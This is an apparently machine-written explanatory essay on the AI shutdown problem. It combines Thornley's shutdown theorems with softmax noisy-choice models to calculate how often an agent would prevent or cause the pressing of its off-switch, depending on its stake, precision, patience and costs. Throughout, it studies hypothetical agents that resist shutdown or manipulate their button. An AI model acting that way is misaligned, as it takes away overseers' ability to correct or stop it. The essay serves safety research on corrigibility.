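# Noisy Choice and Shutdown: Does a Randomly Choosing Agent's Tendency to Interfere with Its Off-Switch Scale with Its Incentives?

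## What do the shutdown theorems assume, and what is a noisy chooser?

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an artificial agent that is capable and useful but still lets people switch it off. Researchers study a deliberately simple case, in which the agent has a shutdown button, and have proved several theorems about such agents. According to these theorems, an agent that cares whether its button stays unpressed has a reason to interfere with it, and an agent competent enough to be useful will usually care.

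The agents in these theorems never choose an option they rank below another. Many real choosers, human and artificial, are noisier. They may pick differently when offered the same options twice, and they sometimes pick the worse one. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have standard models of noisy choice, the best known of which is softmax. An agent's tendency to interfere with its off-switch might grow gradually with what it stands to gain, or it might jump from never to always, depending largely on whether the agent chooses noisily.

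### The button

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out the formal problem. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and shutdown is the bluntest kind of correction. They looked for a utility function, a numerical score that the agent tries to maximize, that would meet five demands. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent a press, and none to cause one. Any further agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal. They knew of no function that met all five. They also stressed that the button is a simple model of correction in general and need not be a literal button.

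The agent described by Soares and colleagues receives its ordinary utility if the button stays unpressed and a separate reward for shutting down if someone presses it. That reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if the button is unpressed, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10%, but doing so reduces its utility in the unpressed case to 9. Under their formula, this manipulation has a higher expected utility than leaving the button alone whenever the shutdown reward is below 7.75. If the agent can instead raise the chance of a press to 90%, with the same loss of utility, it does better by doing so whenever the reward is above 10.25. For rewards between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent does best to leave the button alone. Soares and colleagues suggest a reward equal to the utility available in the unpressed case, here 10, but they consider this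 only a partial solution.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) covers a wider class of agents. They must have preferences, but these need not come from a utility function, and an agent that only acts as if it has preferences counts. The task is to design a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

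The setting for the main result is what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state. The agent has three actions:

- Leave: it leaves the button alone, and the chance of a press is g.
- Prevent: it tries to stop a press, and the chance falls to f.
- Cause: it tries to bring about a press, and the chance rises to h.

So f < g < h. These are the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. The actions change only these chances. Once the button is pressed or has stayed unpressed, the future looks the same whichever action the agent chose. Choosing Prevent or Cause instead of Leave is interference.

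### Three theorems

Thornley's First Theorem connects what an agent prefers with what it does. An agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will choose Prevent, and one that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will choose Cause. The proof needs six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on the menu.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it predicts will follow.
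- It does not mind, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- Shifting probability between things it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X (with Y otherwise) to a lower one.

Thornley calls the last condition Better Chances, and the argument relies mainly on it. Suppose f, g and h are 10%, 50% and 90%. Prevent then gives the agent a 90% chance of an unpressed button, compared with 50% for Leave and 10% for Cause. An agent that prefers the button unpressed must therefore prefer Prevent to both. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the difference or on how much the agent would lose by shutting down. If Prevent lowered the chance of a press only from 50% to 49.9%, the agent would choose it just as reliably.

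An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely do so. Thornley imagines an agent trained to discover facts. It might have a short run before shutdown or a long one, and it might discover anything from 0 to 5 facts in either. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts, because otherwise it would be bad at its job. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run, and the theorem limits how many of these pairs the agent can lack a preference between.

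The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. Say it lacks a preference between 3 facts in a short run and 2 facts in a long run. It prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, so it must also prefer the long run with 3 facts to the short run. Similarly, it must rank every other long run above or below the short one. Each short run therefore has at most one long partner about which the agent has no preference, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 pairs. The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley admits that the example is too tidy, since a useful agent need only generally prefer more facts. Even so, the more finely an agent discriminates between outcomes of the same length, the more often it will have a preference between outcomes of different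 lengths, and those preferences give it a reason to touch the button.

Interfering with an off-switch usually means giving up something, such as time the agent could have spent discovering facts. Thornley's Third Theorem implies that this loss may not deter a patient agent, and a useful agent has to be patient enough to give up some achievement now for more later. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 facts at the first. Then it also prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to discovering 50 facts and shutting down before the second step. It would give up 50 facts to stay on, and a more patient agent would give up more.

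### The step that noise breaks

In Thornley's framework, an agent may choose its action at each step deterministically or stochastically. But if the agent strictly disprefers some action y to another action available in the same state s, then "the agent will deterministically (and hence reliably) not choose y in s". So it can choose randomly only among actions that it does not disprefer, as when it tosses a coin between two equally good ones.

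The proof of the First Theorem uses this assumption only in its last step. The earlier steps show that the agent *prefers* Prevent to both Leave and Cause (or Cause to the other two), and the assumption is needed to conclude that the agent acts on that preference. The other two theorems don't need it because their conclusions are only about preferences. Thornley describes an agent as "willing" to give up 50 facts, but the proof shows only that the agent prefers one of two futures to the other. Concluding that it would actually give up the facts requires the same assumption.

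The model in Soares and colleagues also separates how actions are valued from how the agent chooses between them. Their two theorems compare expected utilities and show that manipulation can have the higher one. Separate equations specify that the agent takes whichever action maximizes expected utility.

A noisy agent can therefore have every incentive that the theorems describe, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will act on them. Thornley reserves the term "shutdown-averse" for an agent that would deterministically choose Prevent, so an agent that picks Leave once in a million occasions is, strictly, not shutdown-averse, even if it blocks its button the other 999,999 times. Thornley advises designers to look for a condition of the theorems that a useful agent could violate. Noise does violate one of the premises, but an agent to which the First Theorem doesn't apply may still interfere.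 It may do so nearly always, hardly ever, or in the direction that it disprefers, and we need a model of the noise to find out which.

Objections to theorems of this kind often concern the conditions on preference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists authors who reject backward induction, independence, transitivity or menu-independence as principles of choice. Noise is a separate issue, because an agent could satisfy all of those principles and still be noisy. Some work on shutdown does consider stochastic choice. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a result by Turner and colleagues (2021) as extending their argument about shutdown avoidance to such choice. However, that argument concerns what agents would tend to do across a wide range of possible goals. It doesn't estimate how often one agent, with one set of goals and a given amount of noise, would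 interfere with its off-switch.

### Softmax choice

The usual way to put noise into a choice is to let better options be more likely without making them certain. Softmax, or Boltzmann, choice does this with an exponential:

P(a) = exp(β · u(a)) / Σ exp(β · u(b)), summing over every available option b

Here u(a) is the utility of option a, and β, the precision, is a positive number that sets how strongly choice depends on utility. Temperature is 1/β, so an agent with a higher temperature chooses more randomly. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls softmax the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. Researchers also use it to model people, and in game theory, players in a quantal response equilibrium choose in this noisy way.

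Take the fact-discovering agent again, with one unit of utility per fact. It can search one of two databases, and it expects 3 facts from the first and 2 from the second. At precision 1 the first database gets a weight of e³, about 20.1, and the second e², about 7.4. The agent therefore picks the better database with probability 20.1/27.5, or 73%. Changing the precision changes the result a good deal:

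| Precision | Temperature | Picks the better database | Picks the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The formula gets simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities:

log [P(a) / P(b)] = β · (u(a) − u(b))

The log-odds increase linearly with the number of facts that separate the databases. At precision 1, each additional fact multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, so an additional fact changes it a lot when it is near 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%.

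As precision increases without limit, the agent approaches an exact maximizer, which is what Thornley assumes. As precision falls to zero, the agent becomes equally likely to choose any available option. At any finite precision, every option has a nonzero probability of being chosen, however bad it is.

Randomness alone does not guarantee this smooth response. Under another common rule, epsilon-greedy, the agent takes its best option most of the time and otherwise picks at random from all its options. Its chance of picking the worse database is the same whether that database is one fact behind or a thousand. If that database becomes even slightly better than the other, the two probabilities swap abruptly.

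### Three routes to the formula

One justification for using an exponential goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Pitis uses a slightly stronger version, in which the odds depend only on the difference between the two utilities. Suppose option A is one unit better than B, and B is one unit better than C. The odds of A over B and of B over C must then be the same number, k. Multiplying them gives the odds of A over C, so a gap of two units means odds of k², a gap of three units means k³, and so on. If better options must also be more likely, the odds must be an exponential function of the gap, and the precision is the logarithm of k.

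The condition is easy to break. Pitis gives an example from Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent draws a random guess at each option's value and takes the option with the highest guess. The guess for A is equally likely to be 2 or 5, and the guess for B is equally likely to be 0 or 4. A wins in three of the four combinations, so the odds of A over B are 3 to 1. If an option C with a fixed value of 3 is added, it wins one of the combinations that A used to win, and the odds of A over B drop to 2 to 1, although nothing about A or B has changed.

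Sometimes breaking it is sensible. Pitis imagines a language model that chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives each response the same probability, so the paraphrases together get about 91% and the one distinct response gets 9%. The same arithmetic applies to ways of preventing a shutdown button from being pressed. Thornley mentions decoy buttons, misleading arguments, threats and enlisting other agents. A modeller who enters ten equally good ways as separate options will predict more interference than one who enters them as a single option, "Prevent", so a softmax prediction depends on how the options are listed.

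The second route keeps exact maximization but adds a random error to the utility of every option before each choice. The agent then takes the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is exactly the two-option softmax. The size of the errors sets the temperature, and at temperature 1 their standard deviation is about 1.3 units of utility. According to Pitis, John Yellott showed in 1977 that with three or more options no other distribution of independent, identically distributed errors satisfies Luce's condition. This model adds a separate error to each option, whereas the related random expected utility model draws an entire utility function at random and then maximizes it.

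In the last route, the agent chooses its own probabilities. It maximizes expected utility plus the temperature times the entropy of its choice. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and is zero if one option is certain and highest if all are equally likely. With the two databases, let p be the probability of picking the better one. Raising p increases expected utility at a rate of one fact per unit of probability. Once p is above one half, raising it also reduces entropy, at a rate equal to the log-odds of p, and the agent multiplies that loss by the temperature. The gain equals the weighted loss when the log-odds equal the precision, which is the softmax answer. It is a separate question whether the agent values entropy or the term is only a convenient description of its noise. The answer affects whether such an agent would have a reason to stay switched on.

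Luce's condition restricts choice only when there are at least three options, because the argument from k to k² needs a third. With only two, there are no other alternatives for the odds to be independent of, and, as Pitis points out, any rule in which the odds rise with the utility difference satisfies the condition. A shutdown-influencing state has three actions, so the condition restricts the agent's choices there to some extent, but it stops doing so if the designers make Cause impossible and only Leave and Prevent remain.

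The choice of rule can greatly change how often rare events happen. A softmax agent with precision 1 picks the better of two databases 73% of the time when they differ by one fact. An agent whose errors follow a normal distribution can be tuned to do the same, which makes the two agents indistinguishable on choices with that gap. With a gap of ten facts, the softmax agent picks the worse database about once in 22,000 choices, and the other agent about once in three billion. A designer who extrapolates from an agent's small mistakes to large stakes is therefore relying on the shape of the curve far outside the data.

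### Precision and scale

As Soares and colleagues note, multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so neither affects what an exact maximizer chooses. Under softmax, adding a constant still has no effect, because it cancels from every ratio of probabilities. But if every utility doubles while the precision stays fixed, all the log-odds double and the agent becomes less noisy.

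An observer therefore cannot separate precision from scale by watching an agent's choices. An agent for which a fact is worth 1 unit, at precision 1, behaves the same as an agent for which a fact is worth 10 units, at precision 0.1. If an agent picks the better database 73% of the time, the observer can infer that the precision times the utility gap is 1, but not the value of either factor. More choices of the same kind do not help, because the formula contains only the product. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

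Fixing the scale of utility means choosing a unit, and temperature is then measured in the same unit. Suppose one fact is worth one unit of utility and an agent has a temperature of 5 facts. The agent picks the better of two databases only 55% of the time when they differ by one fact, but when they differ by 100 facts, it picks the worse one about once in 485 million choices.

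## How often does a softmax agent interfere with its shutdown button?

Thornley's theorems establish which action an agent prefers when it can influence its shutdown button, and softmax turns the strength of a preference into a probability. Together they give a formula for how often the agent interferes. Thornley doesn't make this calculation, but it requires only the three chances f, g and h, a utility function and a precision.

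### From preference to probability

Suppose the agent's future has utility U if the button stays unpressed and S if someone presses it. The difference, D = U − S, is the stake. It is positive if the agent gains by staying on and negative if it gains by shutting down.

If the agent chooses Prevent, the chance of a press is f, so its expected utility is:

(1 − f) · U + f · S = S + (1 − f) · D

If it chooses Leave, the chance is g, and the expected utility is S + (1 − g) · D. Subtracting the second from the first removes S and leaves (g − f) · D. The quantity g − f is the influence, d, which measures how far Prevent lowers the chance of a press. Interfering may also use up something the agent values, such as time for its task, and this cost, c, reduces the advantage of Prevent to dD − c. Under softmax, the log-odds between two options equal the precision times the difference in their utilities,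 so:

log [P(Prevent) / P(Leave)] = β · (dD − c)

Cause raises the chance of a press by h − g, which helps the agent only if its stake is negative:

log [P(Cause) / P(Leave)] = β · (−(h − g) · D − c)

With no cost, the log-odds of Prevent over Leave are proportional to each of the precision, the influence and the stake. This differs greatly from Thornley's result, in which the size of the influence made no difference. If Prevent lowers the chance of a press only from 50% to 49.9%, a softmax agent with a stake of 10 and a precision of 1 has log-odds of 0.01, so it chooses Prevent over Leave 50.25% of the time.

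S drops out of the formula because softmax depends only on differences in utility. Some other noisy rules don't have this property. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes an older rule that makes each option's probability proportional to its payoff. If Prevent, Leave and Cause have expected utilities of 9, 5 and 1, this rule gives them probabilities of 60%, 33% and 7%. Add 100 to each utility and all three probabilities are within two percentage points of a third. An agent that follows this rule would choose almost evenly among the three options if its future were good with or without shutdown. The rule also breaks down when payoffs are negative, which is one reason Goeree and colleagues use the exponential form.

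### Interference with and without a direction

This example again sets f, g and h to 10%, 50% and 90%, with a stake of 10 and no cost. Without S, which has no effect, the utilities of Prevent, Leave and Cause are 9, 5 and 1. The softmax formula gives the probabilities below. The last column is the average of f, g and h, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action.

| Stake | Precision | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Resulting chance of a press |
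|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 47.2% | 31.6% | 21.2% | 39.6% |
| 0 | any | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| −10 | 1 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 89.3% |

At a precision of 1, the agent behaves nearly as Thornley's theorem predicts. At 0.1, it still favours Prevent, but it chooses Cause, the option it ranks lowest, about a fifth of the time.

An agent with no stake interferes two thirds of the time. It has no reason to touch the button and no reason not to, so it is equally likely to choose each of its three options, and two of them are forms of interference. This undirected interference comes from noise alone. The directed tendency is how strongly the agent favours Prevent over Cause, or the reverse, and it comes from the stake. The log-odds of Prevent over Cause are β(h − f)D, which is zero when the stake is zero. The cost of interfering cancels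 if it is the same for both actions.

The total rate of interference is a poor measure of the directed tendency. In the second row of the table, the agent interferes 68.4% of the time, barely more than an agent with no stake, yet it chooses Prevent 2.2 times as often as Cause. As the stake grows from zero, the probability of Prevent rises by almost exactly as much as the probability of Cause falls, so the total hardly changes at first.

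Undirected interference can still change how often the agent shuts down. In the table it leaves the chance of a press at 50%, but only because Prevent and Cause are equally powerful there. Suppose instead that people have more or less decided to press the button, so that f, g and h are 10%, 98% and 99%. Cause can then raise the chance of a press by only one percentage point, while Prevent can lower it by 88. An agent with no preferences that picks among the three at random lowers the chance of a press from 98% to 69%.

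*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) draws a related distinction for AI errors in general. The researchers ran language models many times on each task, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, which recurs across attempts, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. In the 2025 models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

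However, variance is not a close measure of undirected interference. If Leave is the correct action and error is the squared distance from it, which is one standard way to separate variance from consistent error, variance accounts for 50% of the error when the stake is zero. The share is below 100% because even a purely random agent consistently departs from Leave two thirds of the time. With a stake of 10, variance accounts for 46% of the error at a precision of 0.1 and 2% at a precision of 1. The agent with a precision of 0.1 is therefore almost as incoherent, in this sense, as one with no stake, yet it has a marked tendency to stay on, favouring Prevent over Cause by more than two to one.

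The same problem affects a general theorem about noisy agents. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) imagine Pac-Man at a junction, where a ghost will kill him if he goes left and he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right. They assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six orders. An exact maximizer survives in four of the six cases, and a softmax agent with a temperature of 1 is more likely to survive than to die in the same four. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that, at any temperature, if one set of outcomes contains several copies of another, most ways of rearranging the utilities make the larger set at least as likely to be chosen as the smaller one.

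At a higher temperature of 20, though, the Pac-Man agent probably survives in all six cases, including the two in which death is its favourite outcome. When death has a utility of 10, the agent chooses it only 42% of the time and one of the other two outcomes 58% of the time. The theorem therefore covers tendencies that come from the number of options as well as those that come from the agent's preferences. It also counts utility functions, so it doesn't show how often an agent with a particular utility function would avoid shutdown.

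### How smooth is the response?

Suppose the agent can choose only between Prevent and Leave, and let p be the probability of Prevent. If the utility difference between them rises slightly, p rises at a rate of:

β · p · (1 − p)

This rate is highest when p is 50%, where it equals β/4, and it approaches zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The same expression applies with three options if only the utility of Prevent changes. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that, for any number of options and any combination of changes in utility, the change in the probabilities is at most β/2 times the change in the utilities, if both are measured in the same way. Many earlier papers used a limit twice as high, and Nair shows that β/2 cannot be lowered. The limit is β/2 rather than β/4 because it includes both the probability that one option gains and the equal amount that the others lose.

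At any finite precision, a small enough change in the stake produces only a small change in interference. How small it must be depends on the precision, β. For p to rise from 10% to 90%, the utility difference must increase by about 4.4/β. Goeree and colleagues plot the curve for payoff differences from −20 to 20. At a precision of 0.2, the rise takes 22 units and the curve is a gentle S. At a precision of 2, it takes 2.2 units, and the curve looks almost like a step on the same axes.

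At a precision of 100, with an influence of 0.4 and no cost, the probability of Prevent over Leave rises smoothly from 1% to 99% as the stake goes from about −0.11 to 0.11. Researchers who tested this agent only at whole-number stakes would see it never choose Prevent at −1, choose it half the time at 0 and always choose it at 1. They would reasonably conclude that it has an on-off rule. They would need to vary the stake by hundredths to see the smooth curve.

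Goeree and colleagues point out that if the errors in an agent's evaluations are independent and identically distributed, the agent chooses each of two options with 50% probability when their payoffs are equal, and its probability of choosing one over the other never falls as that option's relative payoff rises. Such an agent can therefore favour Prevent over Leave only if dD is greater than c, even if its choice probabilities don't follow the softmax's exponential form.

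Without that condition on the errors, the agent can even choose the worse option more often than the better one. Goeree and colleagues describe two options with payoffs of 1 and 2, where the agent judges the better one correctly but misjudges the worse one. If it overrates the worse option by 2 on 90% of occasions and underrates it by 18 on the rest, its errors average zero, but it picks the worse option 90% of the time. An agent that usually overrates Prevent a little, and occasionally underrates it a lot, would interfere most of the time even if it stood to lose by doing so.

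### When interfering has a cost

If Prevent and Cause have the same influence d and the same cost c, an exact maximizer interferes only when d|D| is greater than c, where |D| is the absolute value of the stake. A softmax agent interferes with some probability at any cost, but as its precision increases, that probability approaches 1 if the cost is below d|D| and 0 if it is above. With an influence of 0.4 and a stake of 10, the threshold is a cost of 4. The table gives the combined rate of Prevent and Cause.

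| Precision | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 4 | Cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% | 63.9% | 59.2% | 56.7% |
| 0.3 | 78.4% | 66.5% | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 50.0% | 4.7% |

When the cost is 5, Leave is the best option, so as the agent's precision increases, it chooses Leave more often and its rate of interference falls towards zero. Making this agent noisier would make it less safe, because it interferes with the button only by mistake.

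When the cost is 2, interference first falls and then rises as precision increases from zero. Compared with Leave, Prevent is better by 2 and Cause is worse by 6, so the probability of Cause initially falls faster than the probability of Prevent rises. Total interference reaches its minimum, 63.7%, at a precision of about 0.14. Beyond that, Cause is so unlikely that its further decline is smaller than the rise in Prevent. The total returns to two thirds at a precision of about 0.3 and then climbs towards 100%.

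The dip is not an improvement, because the agent tries to block shutdown more often. At the dip's lowest point, the agent chooses Prevent 48% of the time and Cause 16%, compared with 33% each at zero precision. Total interference is three percentage points lower, but attempts to block shutdown are 14 points higher. The dip also requires the two forms of interference to be similar in power, since it occurs only if 2c is greater than the stake times Prevent's influence minus Cause's influence, with the subtraction done first. In the case where people had almost decided to press the button, Prevent was 88 times as powerful as Cause, and with the same stake and cost there would be no dip. There is also no dip if the agent can choose only between Prevent and Leave. Interference then starts at 50% and rises steadily.

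Noise also changes how designers should set the reward for shutting down. In the example from Soares and colleagues, an exact maximizer leaves the button alone for any reward between 7.75 and 10.25, and they suggested 10, which makes the stake zero. But an agent that manipulates the button loses one unit of utility only if the button stays unpressed, which has a 10% chance of happening after Cause and a 90% chance after Prevent. The expected loss is therefore 0.1 for Cause and 0.9 for Prevent.

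With a reward of 10, a softmax agent with a precision of 10 chooses Cause 27% of the time. With a reward of 9, Leave is better than both Prevent and Cause by 0.5, and the same agent interferes only 1.3% of the time. The two rewards are equally safe for an exact maximizer, but for a softmax agent at any precision, the midpoint of the safe range is the best choice because it is as far as possible from both edges.

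### What determines the stake

An agent that expects to do something useful in the future usually has more to lose from shutdown if it cares more about the future. Thornley's Third Theorem shows that a more patient agent will give up more to avoid being shut down, and the softmax formula shows how much more often it will interfere with its shutdown button as a result.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs, and nothing after shutdown. It discounts the future, so a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1. Its stake is then:

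D = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent with an influence of 0.4, a precision of 0.1 and no cost chooses Prevent over Leave 60% of the time when its discount factor is 0.9, which makes the stake 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the stake is 100, and the agent chooses Prevent 98% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would choose Leave about once in 200 quadrillion decisions.

The button, the task and the noise are the same for all these agents. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the odds of interference as much as making the agent ten times as precise. The penalty needed to deter an exact maximizer also rises from 4 units to 40, which equals 40 steps of reward.

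Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reach a related conclusion about the share of goals that favour staying on. In their model, an agent in an unfamiliar situation can enter a shutdown state, which gives a reward once, or go to other states, some of which it can revisit. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a revisitable state produces a goal that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. With n such states available, at least n goals favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown, so at least n/(n + 1) of all goals favour staying on. A higher discount factor makes the argument work for more states, which increases n.

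This argument assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that modern systems learn features that carry over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one. This is a good objection about which goals agents end up with, but it doesn't change the effect of patience on the softmax formula, where the goal is fixed and only the discount factor changes.

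The stake can also change when someone asks the agent to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that Thornley's theorem describes agents that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request is evidence that continuing might be disastrous, and an agent that takes this evidence seriously may come to prefer shutdown.

To put numbers on this, suppose the agent normally has a stake of 10, but would have a stake of −100 if carrying on were to cause a disaster. If the request persuades it that the chance of a disaster is 5%, its stake falls to 4.5. At a chance of about 9%, the stake is zero, and at 20% it is −12. For an agent with a precision of 1, no cost and the usual values of f, g and h, the probabilities change as follows:

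| Chance of disaster | Stake | Prevent | Leave | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 83.9% | 13.9% | 2.3% |
| 9.1% | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 20% | −12 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

The request stops the agent from blocking its button, but it never makes Leave the most likely choice. A strong enough warning turns an agent that prevents shutdown into one that causes it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* does not count this as a failure, on the view that there is nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown to avert a catastrophe. It would be a failure by the standards of Soares and colleagues and of Thornley, who want the agent to leave the button to people.

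An agent might also care about complying with requests for its own sake. In the formula, this adds a penalty to Prevent that applies only after a request. If the penalty is 10 units and the stake is still 10, an agent with a precision of 1 chooses Prevent over Leave 0.25% of the time. At a precision of 0.1, it does so 35% of the time. Noise reduces the effect of an agent's respect for instructions on its choices, just as it reduces the effect of its interest in staying on.

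### Does noise make an agent safe?

A very noisy agent hardly responds to its stake, so designers might hope to make an agent safe by making it noisy. Thornley's fact-discovering agent, with its 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, is a test case. If utility equals the number of facts found and precision is 0.1, the agent has a 38% to 62% chance of picking the long run in every pair. Even when the long run offers five facts and the short run offers none, the agent picks the short run more than a third of the time.

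But the agent is also bad at its job. Offered five facts or four in runs of the same length, it picks five only 52.5% of the time. Given a choice of all six outcomes, from no facts to five, it averages 2.8 facts, compared with 2.5 for an agent that picks completely at random. Raising the precision fixes this, and at the same time makes the agent nearly certain to take a long run that offers more:

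| Precision | Picks five facts over four | Average facts from all six outcomes | Picks a long run with five facts over a short run with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.79 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.43 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.95 | 99.99997% |

Pitis proves that noise never improves the performance of such an agent, even over many steps. The proof uses the fact that a softmax agent of this kind maximizes its expected return plus the temperature times the entropy of its choices. If two agents differ only in temperature, each must score at least as high as the other when this sum is calculated at its own temperature. Both conditions can hold only if the hotter agent's choices have at least as much entropy. Since the cooler agent scores at least as high at its own temperature with no more entropy, its expected return must also be at least as high.

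This is a problem for any plan to keep an agent noisy. If training rewards performance and can affect the agent's precision, it will favor raising the precision and never lowering it. An agent that was safe because it was noisy would become less safe as it improved.

One level of noise can make the agent both safe and useful only if the stake is very small. Suppose the agent must pick the better of two databases 95% of the time when they differ by one fact, and must choose Prevent over Leave no more than 55% of the time. The first requirement means its precision, β, must be at least 2.94. The second means that, with no cost, β·dD can be at most 0.2, so dD must be below 0.07 facts. With an influence of 0.4, the agent's entire future after the button must then be worth less than about a sixth of a fact. Any agent with a worthwhile task ahead of it would exceed that, and even a 55% rate is hardly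 safe if the agent faces its button more than once.

The hope would be more reasonable if the noise affected only decisions about the button, because an agent could then be precise about facts and random about whether it stays on. But softmax with a single precision doesn't allow this, since it treats a fact gained by avoiding shutdown like any other fact.

Giving the agent a reason to leave the button alone is more promising, because greater precision then makes the agent safer. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes such an agent, whose utility has five parts: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The parts are weighted so that the task can never outweigh the safety parts. Nayebi allows for the agent having learned a slightly wrong utility function and planning imperfectly.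 In a single decision, the chance of a safety failure is then at most a constant times the planning error plus four times the learning error. The constant is smaller when the gaps between safe and unsafe options are larger. The bound holds because every failure lowers the agent's utility by at least a certain amount, so an agent that loses little utility overall cannot fail often.

This type of bound is very loose for a softmax agent. For the agent above with a cost of 5 and a precision of 3, Leave is better than Prevent by 1 unit. Pitis gives a limit on how much utility an agent can lose to noise, which for a single choice among three options is log(3)/β, or 0.37 units here. Since the agent loses at least 1 unit each time it interferes, it can interfere at most 37% of the time. The softmax formula gives a rate of 4.7%, which falls exponentially as the precision or the margin increases.

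But precision keeps the agent away from its button only if the margin has the right sign. If the agent has learned to value its deference too little, or its future is worth more than the designers expected, dD may exceed c. The same precision would then make the agent almost certain to interfere.

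## Does it matter whether the randomness lies in the choice or in the goals?

A softmax agent has one goal and pursues it unreliably. An agent could also be unpredictable because its goal changes from one occasion to the next, even if it pursues each goal without error. An observer who only counted choices might not be able to tell the two apart. But they can behave very differently at a shutdown button, especially when they can barely change the probability that it is pressed.

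*Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) sets out the standard model of changing goals. Before each choice, the agent draws a utility function at random, then takes the option with the highest expected utility under that function. The options are lotteries, meaning that each has a known probability of leading to each outcome. Prevent, Leave and Cause are lotteries with two possible outcomes: someone presses the button or nobody does.

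Noise can also be independent of both the goal and the options. In constant-error models such as epsilon-greedy choice, the agent acts at random on a fixed share of occasions. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, calls the chance of such an error a tremble probability and links it to lapses of attention and simple mistakes in responding.

### When the agent has little influence

Suppose, as before, that the chance of a press is 10% after Prevent and 50% after Leave. We can picture this as a single random draw that settles whether the button is pressed after each action. In 10% of cases someone presses it whichever action the agent takes, and in 50% of cases nobody does. The agent's choice matters only in the other 40%, where someone presses the button after Leave but not after Prevent, and this 40% is the influence, d.

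Each action is therefore a mixture:

Prevent = d · (unpressed) + (1 − d) · R

Leave = d · (pressed) + (1 − d) · R

R is a lottery over the cases the agent can't affect. Here it leads to a press one time in six and is the same in both lines.

Gul and Pesendorfer proved that an agent's choices fit their model exactly when its choice probabilities meet a short list of conditions. Under one of these, Linearity, mixing every option on a menu with the same lottery, in the same proportion, must not change the agent's choice probabilities. This applies to Prevent and Leave, so however small the agent's influence d is, it must choose Prevent over Leave exactly as often as it would choose an unpressed button over a pressed one if it could simply decide. This is because each utility function the agent draws gives it some stake D, and Prevent is then better than Leave by dD, which is positive whenever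 D is.

Under softmax, the size of dD matters as well as its sign. Suppose three agents, one of each type, would all choose unpressed over pressed 99% of the time if they could decide outright. The softmax agent's log-odds are then 4.6, and they shrink in proportion to its influence. With no cost, the agents choose Prevent over Leave at these rates:

| Influence | Softmax | Random expected utility | Constant error |
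|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 99% | 99% |
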